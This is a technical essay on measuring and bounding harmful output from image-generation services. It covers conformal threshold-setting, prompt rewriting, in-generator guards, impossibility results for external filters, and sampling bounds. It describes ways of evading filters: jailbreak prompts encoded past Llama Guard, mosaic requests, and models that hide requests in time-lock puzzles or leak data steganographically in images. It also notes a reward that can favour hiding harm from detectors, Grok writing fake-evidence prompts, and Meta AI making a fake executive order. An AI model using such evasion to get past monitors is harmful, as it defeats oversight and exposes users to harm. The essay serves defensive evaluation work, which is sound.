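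They tested this with the image model FLUX on a benchmark of 800 prompts, using half for calibration and half for testing, with up to 16 candidates per prompt. One vision-language model screened the candidates and a different one scored the released images. Risk measured how badly an image failed to follow its prompt, and the target was 0.30. A threshold set on individual images gave a risk of 0.310 among released images, while one set on the output of the complete procedure gave 0.162. These figures aren't harm rates, but the argument applies to any loss.

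### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Most detectors produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which to block an image. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to choose this threshold with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample, however good or bad the detector is.

For an output gate, the provider first collects n images from before the gate and has people label them. At each threshold, an image has a loss of 1 if it is harmful and the gate would release it, and 0 otherwise. The provider then picks the least strict threshold that satisfies

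(harmful calibration images released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable risk. With 999 images and a limit of 1%, the gate may release at most nine harmful calibration images. With fewer than 99 images, no threshold meets a 1% limit and the method blocks everything.

The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the next, unseen image is added to the calibration set and its label and score are known. The provider could then choose a threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 images at or below α. The unseen image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would also be at most α. In practice the provider doesn't know the label, so the "+ 1" in the numerator counts the unseen image's loss as the largest possible. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and a stricter threshold can never increase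 the loss.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the new example, so a provider with an unlucky calibration set may exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

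The guarantee also covers the chance that an image is harmful *and* released, which is lower than the share of harmful images among those released. If a gate blocks 90% of images and releases a harmful image on 1% of requests, 10% of released images are harmful. A provider can instead calibrate on harmful images alone to limit the miss rate. With 99 harmful images and a 5% limit, it would choose the least strict threshold that misses no more than four. That guarantee doesn't depend on how common harm is, but it doesn't limit false alarms.

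All of this requires the calibration images and the next image to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. It fails if the supplier updates the model, if a news event changes what users ask for, or if the provider calibrates on images that have already passed a gate. Four images from each of 250 prompts are not 1,000 exchangeable images, because images from the same prompt resemble one another more than they resemble an image from a new prompt.

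The most serious failure comes from users who search for prompts that get past the safeguards. A user who chooses the next prompt because the last one nearly worked is not drawing from the calibration distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover what that user will find. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduce an extension to distribution shift, but a provider would presumably need to know how its users' prompts had shifted, and it rarely knows this when the user is an attacker.

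### Calibrating a service that retries

Automatic regeneration can break the proof even when prompts are exchangeable. Suppose the first image for a prompt is harmless with a risk score of 0.4, and the second is harmful but mistakenly scores 0.1. A gate that blocks scores above 0.5 releases the harmless image. A stricter gate that blocks scores above 0.2 rejects that image and releases the harmful one, so the loss rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a stricter gate can increase the loss, the true risk can be arbitrarily close to the maximum possible loss.

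Their remedy is to treat each threshold as though it had the worst loss found at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the gate very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts, showing first that a steadily falling loss keeps the chosen threshold stable when one example is removed from the data, and then that this stability gives the guarantee. Other procedures could therefore have the guarantee too if their thresholds are stable for a different reason.

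*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that, with m candidate thresholds and n calibration examples, the risk exceeds the limit by an amount of order √(log m / n). For 201 thresholds and 10,000 prompts, that expression is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. An excess of that size may be tolerable for a limit of 10%, but not for a limit of 1%.

Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by running the whole procedure, including retries, on each calibration prompt. They fix a list of thresholds in advance, compute an upper bound on the released risk for each, and choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the limit. Unlike the conformal guarantee, this one holds with a stated probability, such as 90%, for the chosen threshold. It also covers the average risk among released images, which is the risk users face.

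The guarantee requires a large sample. With 201 thresholds, 400 prompts that all receive an image and a confidence of 90%, the safety margin is 9.8 percentage points. This margin was workable for Yin and colleagues because their limit was 30%. At a limit of 1%, the same bound would need about 38,000 prompts even if none of them led to a harmful image. They note that sharper bounds can replace it, and a provider would certainly want one for rare harms.

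### Rewriting the prompt

Blocking leaves the user with no image, which is frustrating when a small change would have produced an acceptable one. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that adds words to a prompt to steer the generator away from unsafe images. It works by sending prompts and examining the resulting images, without using the model's weights or internal signals.

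To set up DiSCO, the operator generates images with the system it wants to protect, and people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe ones as references. At run time, a detector checks the first image for each prompt, and DiSCO changes the prompt only if the detector flags that image. A language model, Llama 3 8B, proposes four possible tokens to add to the end of the prompt. DiSCO generates a rough image for each version and uses the CLIP model to convert it into a list of numbers representing its content. It gives a version a higher score the more these numbers resemble those of the safe references and the less they resemble those of the unsafe ones. DiSCO keeps the best four versions and extends each in four ways, repeating this until it has added 12 tokens. The system then generates the final image from the highest-scoring prompt.

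Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO with four sets of prompts that earlier researchers had designed to elicit nudity. They used four ordinary image generators and four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with existing defences. The table gives the share of prompts whose image the detector NudeNet flagged, averaged over the four attacks:

| System | Without DiSCO | With DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% | 46.2% |
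| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| Flux | 40.7% | 22.1% |
| SD 1.4 with SLD-Max | 40.7% | 23.0% |
| SD 1.4 with SAFREE | 28.3% | 12.6% |
| SD 1.4 with RECE | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| SD 1.4 with ESD | 11.7% | 4.8% |

The average across all eight systems fell from 32.9% to 18.8%. When Zhang and colleagues applied DiSCO to harmless captions, a measure of how well images matched their prompts fell by about 5%. The added words occasionally introduced unrelated content that was common in the training data, such as the cartoon Minions.

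These results probably overstate what the search itself achieves. Zhang and colleagues used NudeNet both to select the prompts DiSCO would rewrite and to score the results. If NudeNet passed a prompt's first image, they counted the prompt as safe with or without DiSCO, so the measured rate could only fall or stay the same. Any nudity that NudeNet missed in those first images is absent from both columns. In a separate test on 340 prompts whose first image NudeNet had flagged, it still flagged 63.1% after DiSCO rewrote them, compared with 73.2% after adding a random suffix. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the prompt at all, and the guided search added about ten percentage points.

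The measurement is still better than having a gate check itself, because DiSCO chooses words using human-labelled references and does not use NudeNet during the search. Zhang and colleagues also scored the four defended systems with another detector, Q16, on prompts from seven categories of harm. Depending on the defence, the average share of flagged images across categories started between 9.8% and 35.6% and fell to between 3.1% and 18.4%.

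A provider should compare DiSCO with simply blocking the flagged images, which would have brought the NudeNet figures to zero. Rewriting mainly helps the user, who may now get a picture, and the provider still has to block any unsafe images that get through. It is also slow, since the default search makes 180 trial images and took 72 to 140 seconds per flagged prompt. Zhang and colleagues limited the computation by rendering trial images with only four denoising steps, a setting that a commercial API may not offer. Collecting the 25 unsafe reference images would also be hard if the supplier withholds unsafe images. All the systems in the main tests had openly available weights, so it isn't clear how well the method would work through a commercial API.

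### Safeguards inside the generator

A model supplier can intervene at points that the provider cannot reach. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba with three such safeguards, none of which changes the generator's weights. The generator's text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which a small classifier uses to identify and block the most dangerous requests. For prompts of intermediate risk, a second component alters those numbers to remove directions associated with concepts such as nudity or blood. About halfway through denoising, a detector examines an estimate of the finished picture and can stop the process.

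Wang and colleagues compared this with a conventional outer guardrail made up of a prompt classifier and a detector for finished images. They used 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore, five protected cartoon characters and harmless requests. The safety rate is the share of requests that end in a safe image or a block. Disturbance is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks or noticeably alters.

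| Generator | Safety, no guardrail | Safety, outer | Safety, InGuard | Disturbance, outer | Disturbance, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

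The two approaches were nearly equal on safety, differing by about two prompts in 10,000 for Qwen-Image. Working inside the generator helped mainly by disturbing far fewer harmless requests. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, since InGuard's blocking thresholds were specific to each generator and the outer guardrail's were not.

The safety rates count blocked requests as successes, and they are worse when only released images are counted. With Z-Image-Turbo, the outer guardrail released harmful images on 1.82% of requests. It must have blocked at least 47% of requests to reach that figure, so at least 3.4% of the images it released were harmful. One AI model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled both the prompts and the images, and its labels were used for both training and evaluation. A manual audit of about 1,000 images found its accuracy to be above 98%. But the failures that remain under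 InGuard amount to only 1.2% to 2.1% of requests, so labelling errors could account for a sizeable part of them, or could have hidden as many more. Wang and colleagues also used one fixed random seed, so their results cover only a single attempt at each prompt.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, developed a simpler way to stop generation early. Many diffusion models run their network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and use the difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. Li and colleagues summarised this difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and fed the summaries to a linear classifier, whose output after step 15 determines whether generation stops. For each generator and type of harm, they trained the classifier on 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones.

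Across five generators, the method caught 92% to 96% of unsafe inputs while wrongly stopping 5% of ordinary harmless ones. Stopping early cut the time spent on those requests by 61% to 72%. But on one set of attack prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method missed about 22% of unsafe inputs. If a prompt produces a harmful image 30% of the time, a gate with that miss rate would release at least one harmful image in 20 independent attempts about 74% of the time.

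Li and colleagues also use a conformal rule to set the threshold, but theirs limits how often the system makes the opposite error of stopping a harmless request. They run the classifier on 200 safe examples and stop a new request only if fewer than 15 of those examples score at least as high as it does. The limit holds if future safe requests are exchangeable with those 200. The rule gives no guarantee about how many harmful requests get through.

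### Learning from a detector's labels

Some safeguards use a program trained to steer the generator towards images that a detector rates as safe. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) trained a small controller that adjusts the image every few denoising steps. They rewarded it when the estimated risk fell and penalised it if the finished image still looked unsafe. The risk scores came from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, or from a faster program that Han and Lee trained to imitate them.

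On attack prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of images that the two detectors scored as unsafe fell from 49% to 17%. Han and Lee checked the results with Q16, which was not used in training, and found a similar fall from 51% to 18%. This is good evidence that the controller did more than exploit quirks of its own detectors, but weaker evidence about harms that all three detectors miss. Han and Lee concede that the accuracy of their risk estimate is "fundamentally bounded by the coverage and biases" of the detectors used to train it. An attacker who had access to the control system's internals and optimised against the whole system raised the risk estimator's miss rate from 4% to 17%.

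A detector's blind spots can therefore pass into the generator. The reward rises whether the controller makes an image safer or only makes the harm harder to detect. A provider that gates the output with the same detector would probably catch fewer of the remaining harmful images than its earlier tests suggested. Two independent detectors that each miss 5% of harmful images would together miss 0.25%, but two copies of the same detector still miss 5%. A provider should ask which detectors the supplier used in training and filtering before counting its own gate as a second layer of protection.

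## Whether filters outside the model can be enough

A provider whose filters miss too much can buy better ones or add more layers. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no amount of external filtering can make an arbitrary model safe, if some widely held assumptions in cryptography are true. The proofs are about language models and apply only partly to image services.

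### The argument about prompt filters

The argument has five premises.

1. The filter sits outside the model. Its builders may query the model while they train the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's weights.
2. Some prompts make the model produce harmful output.
3. Ordinary prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through. Otherwise it could succeed by refusing everything.
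4. The filter does far less computing per request than the model.
5. Time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve, however many processors work on it in parallel.

From these premises, Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of ordinary prompts, there is a model and a source of disguised prompts that together defeat every such filter. The disguised prompts draw harmful output from the model, but the filter cannot distinguish them from ordinary ones because each hides a request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. On ordinary prompts, the model almost always behaves as a normal model would.

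The formal proof uses a puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Nobody has proved that the puzzle has no shortcut, but decades of experience support that assumption. A quantum computer could break the puzzle, and Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with newer puzzles that may resist quantum computers.

### Computational indistinguishability

Cryptographers measure how well a program tells two sources of prompts apart by its advantage, the gap between the probabilities that it flags a prompt from each source. The sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if every program within a stated limit on computing has a negligible advantage, and this is the exact sense in which a filter within that limit "cannot tell" them apart. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as λ grows, where λ is the security parameter,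 roughly the length of the cryptographic key.

If the first source produces disguised harmful prompts and the second ordinary ones, a is the filter's sensitivity and b its false positive rate. The difference a − b is then Youden's J, the quantity in the denominator of the correction formula for detector error. So the theorem states that every sufficiently fast filter has a J near zero on these prompts. A filter that blocks 2% of ordinary prompts will block about 2% of the disguised ones. (For this theorem the proof gives a slightly weaker bound, in which the advantage shrinks only as some power of 1/λ.)

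A program with more time might separate the two sources easily. The theorem assumes a filter weaker than the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain why in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem. If the filter were as capable as the model, the provider could use the filter's model instead of the untrusted one. That filter would also need to be aligned. The theorem does not rule out such a filter, though the notes add that prompts designed to fool it might still succeed.

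### Filters that check outputs or rewrite prompts

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it sees both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues show that this is not always enough. For any harmless model whose outputs are varied enough, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The measure of harm represents what eventually happens in the world, and computing it may take longer than running the filter.

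This theorem matters only where harm is hard to judge from the output. Ball and colleagues accept that if harm is easy to recognise, "output filters are trivial to construct".

Another kind of filter alters a prompt before passing it on. The result for these filters depends on watermarks, hidden signals that identify a text's origin. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then for some model and some source of prompts, hidden requests survive any efficient filter that makes only those edits.

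| Filter | Limit on the filter's computing | What the model does | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Far less time than the model | Solves puzzles hidden in prompts | Time-lock puzzles |
| Checks prompts | Any polynomial time | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions |
| Checks prompts | Any polynomial time | Publishes a key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption |
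| Checks outputs | Efficient, but may exceed the model's time | Conceals harm in its outputs | Time-lock puzzles |
| Alters prompts | Efficient, with a limited set of edits | Recovers requests from edited prompts | A watermark that survives the edits |

Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for feasible computing. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The two versions that use keys defeat much stronger filters, but they need a model that cooperates with the attacker. In the main version, any user can trigger the harmful behaviour without sharing a secret with the model.

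The DiSCO defence makes a narrow edit, adding up to 12 tokens to a risky prompt, so a hidden request could plausibly survive it. It is less clear whether a hidden request would survive a service that rewrites the whole prompt. Ball and colleagues note that no current watermark survives every possible edit.

### How well the prompt result fits image services

The premise that the filter is much weaker than the model is doubtful for images. The ICLR version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safety filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models. But some image generators are smaller than this filter, such as the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 in the InGuard tests. A provider also has a good reason to run a filter more capable than its generator, because a model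 that judges pictures well may be unable to draw them and so cannot simply replace the generator.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide, because the theorem concerns computing time and a diffusion model runs its network many times for each image. The theorem also assumes a very wide gap in computing time between the filter and the generator. If the puzzle takes t steps to solve, the theorem covers filters that run in less than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε at one half, a trillion-step puzzle would defeat filters limited to fewer than about a million steps. A filter that uses a tenth or a hundredth of the generator's computing time may fall outside the theorem. The result also describes what happens as λ grows and gives no figures for a real filter.

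Prompt length matters too, because a prompt must be unpredictable enough to conceal a puzzle. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so a ten-word prompt holds about 50 bits, which is far too few. Longer prompts hold more, and a picture that a user uploads for editing holds much more.

The theorem probably still largely applies when the output is a picture instead of text. The prompts are still text, and the vulnerable model in the proof recovers the hidden request and passes it to an ordinary model, which could presumably be an image generator. But an output detector would still check the resulting picture, and it would be as likely to catch nudity requested in disguise as nudity requested openly. For visible harm, the theorem is a reason not to rely on a prompt filter alone.

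### Pictures whose harm is hard to see

The output theorem does not limit a nudity detector in the same way, because a viewer can recognise nudity from the pixels. It looks more relevant to the forged certificates and misleading leaflets in FVH-Bench, whose harm depends on facts outside the picture, though the comparison is inexact. The harm in the proof is hard to detect because a cryptographic puzzle hides it, whereas a leaflet that tells seriously ill people to stay at home is in plain language. One method caught about nine in ten of the harmful FVH-Bench images, so a capable model with a good policy can judge much of this harm.

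A picture with a hidden message fits the theorem much better. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, generated pictures of subjects such as a horse running through a meadow and hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in some of them. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of those pictures, which looked ordinary. Under standard assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish such pictures from normal output. A supplier's model could in principle leak private data this way through a service whose detector found nothing unusual in the pictures.

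Their generator, Janus-Pro-7B, builds a picture token by token, as the language models in Ball and colleagues' proofs build text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every next token, and the proof uses these probabilities to hide information in the model's random choices and recover it exactly. The proof therefore seems likely to extend to image generators of this type.

A diffusion model's main random choice is the noise drawn at the start. To extend the output theorem, someone would have to show that noise carrying a hidden puzzle is computationally indistinguishable from ordinary noise. They would also have to show that a recipient can recover the puzzle from the finished picture despite errors from denoising, rounding and compression. If the two kinds of noise are computationally indistinguishable, the pictures made from them should be too, because a program that could tell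 the two kinds of picture apart could also tell the noise apart by running the generator first.

Work on watermarks suggests that at least the version with a secret key is achievable. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) tested its watermark by training several models to detect it without the key. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) proves that someone who can only choose among N finished, independent pictures can raise the chance of detecting the watermark in a single picture to at most N times the false positive rate. Hiding a long message in one picture therefore requires control over the generation process, which a model supplier has and an ordinary user does not.

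Kalai and colleagues propose a defence that does not inspect the picture. It uses several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. A randomly chosen model generates a picture, and the procedure computes the probability that each model would have produced it. The procedure tends to reject a picture that one model is likely to produce and the others are not. After R rejections it returns nothing. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. If those models would produce a given hidden message once in a billion pictures and R is 4, the chance that the procedure outputs that message is at most four in a billion.

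In a test with three sources, one of which hid numbers in its pictures, the procedure returned no doctored pictures across 30 prompts. It returned nothing for 37% of the prompts when R was 1, but returned a picture for every prompt when R was 4. This was an easy case because the two honest sources were the same model. Two different generators would rarely assign similar probabilities to the same picture, so the procedure would often return nothing. It also needs those probabilities, and a service that returns only finished pictures does not supply them.

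### Is a perfect image filter possible in principle?

An older line of argument uses computability instead of cryptography. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite string of text. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines correctly whether an output breaks it. Some policies are undecidable, such as one that forbids all programs that would ever perform a harmful action.

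This result does not apply to images of a fixed size, because there are only finitely many of them. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 25 million bits to store without compression, so there are about 2 to the power of 25 million possible pictures. In principle, a perfect filter could hold a list of the forbidden ones. Nobody could compile or store such a list, and Ball and colleagues' theorems address this remaining problem of the resources a filter needs. The list would also work only for a policy that sorts pictures by their pixels alone, which a rule about consent does not do.

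Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts and still make almost no mistakes on the ones people produce when they aren't looking for its mistakes.

In some attacks, no single output contains anything for a filter to detect. Ball and colleagues describe work by Glukhov and others (2024) on "mosaic" prompts, which split a harmful request into harmless parts. A user could ask an image service separately for a blank certificate, an official-looking seal and a signature, then combine them elsewhere into a forged certificate.

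### Does the result apply to real models?

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system". Ball and colleagues proved something weaker. As Marinov and Fitzgerald explain, the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to attack. The proof builds a new, vulnerable model around an honest one, and perhaps no supplier has ever made anything like it.

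Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but say that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. Their example is Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. The example shows that such results deserve attention, but not how often contrived weaknesses become real, since the ones that never do go unreported.

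Their experiments are better evidence. When they put 1,097 jailbreak prompts into simple codes, the share that passed the filter Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the code. These figures count every prompt that passed the filter, whether or not a model then obeyed it. But in a follow-up study, Fairoze and colleagues (2025) got several commercial chatbots to decode such prompts and answer them. Real language models can therefore do something like what the proof requires, although nobody built them for it. A diffusion model with a simple text encoder probably could not decode such a prompt, but an image service might if a language model interprets the request before the generator draws it.

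Ball and colleagues also argue that an outside party's filter ought to work whatever is inside the model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that it falls short. This is a good argument against a regulator or hosting platform certifying one filter for every model. It is weaker for a provider that uses one generator and can test its filter on it.

The paper concludes that auditors should have access to a model's weights and that spending on safety should match spending on capability. The theorems partly support both recommendations, but they do not show that access to the weights would be enough to find the hidden behaviour.

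Under these assumptions, no external filter of the kinds in the theorems works for every possible model, though a filter may still work well on a particular model.

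## Failure rates measured on a sample of prompts

A provider with one generator can measure how often its own service fails without working out what a filter would do on every possible model. The result is an upper bound on the failure rate for a stated distribution of prompts. This bound is probably the strongest safety claim a provider can support from outputs alone, because it holds regardless of the model's internals. It requires only random sampling, a service that does not change, and a way of recognising harm with a known error rate.

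A complete claim about a failure rate specifies the prompt distribution, the period and the detector. For example, a claim might be that, at 95% confidence, fewer than one in 1,000 of the prompts that users sent in October would yield an image that the provider's reviewers call harmful, if run on the service as it stood on 31 October.

### The bound from a clean test

Let p be the true failure rate. The provider draws n prompts at random, generates one image for each and finds nothing harmful. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

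(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. The last column below applies this bound to a service that makes 10 million images a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Harmful images a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
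| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

If 3,000 test prompts produce no harmful images, the provider can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For a generator that makes 10 million images a day, that result is compatible with anything from zero to about 10,000 harmful images a day. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a run of 3,000 tests would produce no harmful images at most one time in 20.

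If some tests fail, the bound is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would occur 5% of the time. With 3,000 tests, one failure raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, two raise it to 0.21% and five to 0.35%. A provider should plan for some failures, because even a service with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A repaired service needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because blocking the prompts that failed would be enough to pass the original tests, even if similar prompts outside the sample still fail.

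Published reports of zero failures rarely include an upper bound on the true failure rate. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* describes a test of text chatbots in which the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search basic questions about US elections. In 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors, and in 2026 neither tool made any. The nonprofit collected almost 1,000 responses across both tools and both years. If all of them had come from one tool in 2026, the upper bound would be 0.3%, so the real bound for each tool must be higher. The zero also depended on what counted as an error. The study counted incomplete lists of candidates separately, and ChatGPT gave incomplete lists for governor primaries 88.9% of the time.

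### Dividing by sensitivity

The bound so far assumes that whoever examines the images recognises every harmful one. If a detector does the first pass, some harmful images go past it. Suppose that people then check each image the detector flags and discard the false alarms. The confirmed failures make up a share p × sensitivity of all images, so the bound applies to that product, and the bound on p itself is

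(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / sensitivity

If 3,000 tests produce no confirmed failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends on what share of harmful images the detector catches. The bound is 0.11% with the best detector in the FVH-Bench tests, which caught 90.8%, and 6.2% with the worst, which caught 1.6%.

Having people review only the flagged images saves a lot of labelling. A detector with a specificity of 98% would flag about 60 of 3,000 harmless images, so people would check 60 images instead of 3,000. Reviewers also clear the false alarms, so the estimated failure rate no longer depends as heavily on specificity as it does when a formula is used to correct the raw flags.

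The detector's sensitivity is also an estimate, so the provider can split the permitted 5% error equally between the two measurements and calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. If the detector caught 90 of 100 known harmful images, its true sensitivity could be as low as 82%. The clean run gives an upper bound of 0.123% on the rate of detected failures, and dividing by 0.82 gives about 0.15% for all failures. This bound is 50% higher than the 0.10% from a perfect detector, and equals about 15,000 images a day at the scale above.

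### Images from the same prompt

Ten images from each of 300 prompts provide less information than one image from each of 3,000 prompts. If a generator draws one harmless picture of a village fair, the next nine from the same prompt will very likely be harmless too, and they add little information about other prompts.

Survey statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if images from one prompt are no more alike than images from different prompts, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With m images per prompt, n images are worth roughly

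n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tests.

| Correlation ρ | 3,000 images from 300 prompts are worth | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 tests | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 1,071 tests | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 545 tests | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 tests | 0.99% |

A provider cannot estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because it cannot see whether failures cluster within prompts. A cautious provider would therefore count prompts, not images, and claim a bound of 0.99%, which holds whatever the correlation. The extra images also support a claim about users who retry. If 300 prompts each produce ten clean images, the provider can claim that at most 0.99% of prompts would produce any harm within ten attempts.

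Prompts can also cluster. One user may send 50 versions of the same request in an evening, and a template can generate hundreds of near-copies. A provider that samples from its logs can draw users at random and take one request from each, weighting the results by how much each user generates.

### Testing risky prompts more heavily

A simple random sample spends nearly all its tests on requests that were never going to cause trouble. A *stratified* sample divides the traffic into groups, tests each group separately and weights the results by W, each group's share of the traffic:

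p = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + …

Suppose a service's prompt filter marks 1% of requests as risky. If 5% of those requests and one in 100,000 of the others produce harmful output, the overall failure rate is about 0.051%. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain around 30 risky ones and one or two failures. The standard error of the estimate would be 0.041 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Testing 1,500 requests from each group instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.010 points. A simple random sample would need more than 50,000 tests to match that.

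Stratified sampling doesn't improve the guaranteed upper bound in the same way. With no failures in 1,500 tests of ordinary requests and 75 failures in 1,500 tests of risky ones, the combined 95% bound is about 0.3%. The simple random sample would have given 0.16% with one failure or 0.21% with two. Moving tests to the risky group leaves fewer for ordinary requests, which make up 99% of the traffic, so the bound has to allow for failures that 1,500 tests could have missed. Stratified sampling is therefore useful for estimating the failure rate, but poor for proving that the rate is tiny unless most of the tests stay in the ordinary group.

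Stratified sampling also reduces the number of prompts needed to support a claim about one type of request. To show that fewer than 1% of requests naming a living politician lead to harm, a provider needs to test about 300 such requests and find no harm. If these requests make up 1% of traffic, a simple random sample would need 30,000 prompts to include that many.

### Stopping a test early

Sequential testing lets the provider stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald worked out the standard method in the 1940s. The provider chooses a failure rate it would be happy with, say 0.02%, and one it must not accept, say 0.1%. After each test, it divides the probability of the results so far under the bad rate by their probability under the good rate. Each harmful image multiplies this ratio by five, and each clean one reduces it by about 0.08%. The service passes if the ratio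 falls below 1/19 and fails if it rises above 19. With these limits, the probability of failing a service that has the good rate is roughly 5%, and so is the probability of passing one that has the bad rate.

With these numbers, a service passes after about 3,700 tests if none fail, and each failure adds about 2,000 tests. It fails if two of the first 340 tests fail. A plan with a fixed sample size and the same error risks would need about 9,150 tests and allow four failures. Wald's method needs about 5,500 tests on average for a service at the good rate and about 3,300 for one at the bad rate.

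A provider has to choose its stopping rule before testing begins. If it instead recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate during testing and stops when the bound drops below 0.1%, it could stop after 3,000 tests with no failures, about 4,740 with one, or about 6,300 with two. A service whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% would pass at one of those three points 9.4% of the time, nearly double the 5% risk implied by a 95% bound. The risk grows if the provider continues testing beyond the third point.

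### The Brennan Center's election images

Most public tests of commercial generators instead check whether a service will make a particular kind of harmful picture when someone requests it directly.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again in October. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, described the method in Hendrix's interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). The researchers started with false claims that recur at every US election, such as rigged machines and ballots that appear after the polls close, and asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence supporting them. Most refused, but Grok wrote all 100. Norden said every image generator produced "at least a decent number" of images that the researchers judged deceptive. Because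 the requests were hand-picked by people trying to obtain fakes, the result shows that the failures exist but doesn't give a failure rate.

The October round reused the spring prompts. Some of the results were better than the title of the Brennan Center's report on it, Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026), suggests. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that one company had made significant improvements, two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the others had changed little. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives examples. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in response to election-fraud prompts, but now consistently answered them with cartoons. Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, though EconoTimes notes that an invisible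 one remained. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

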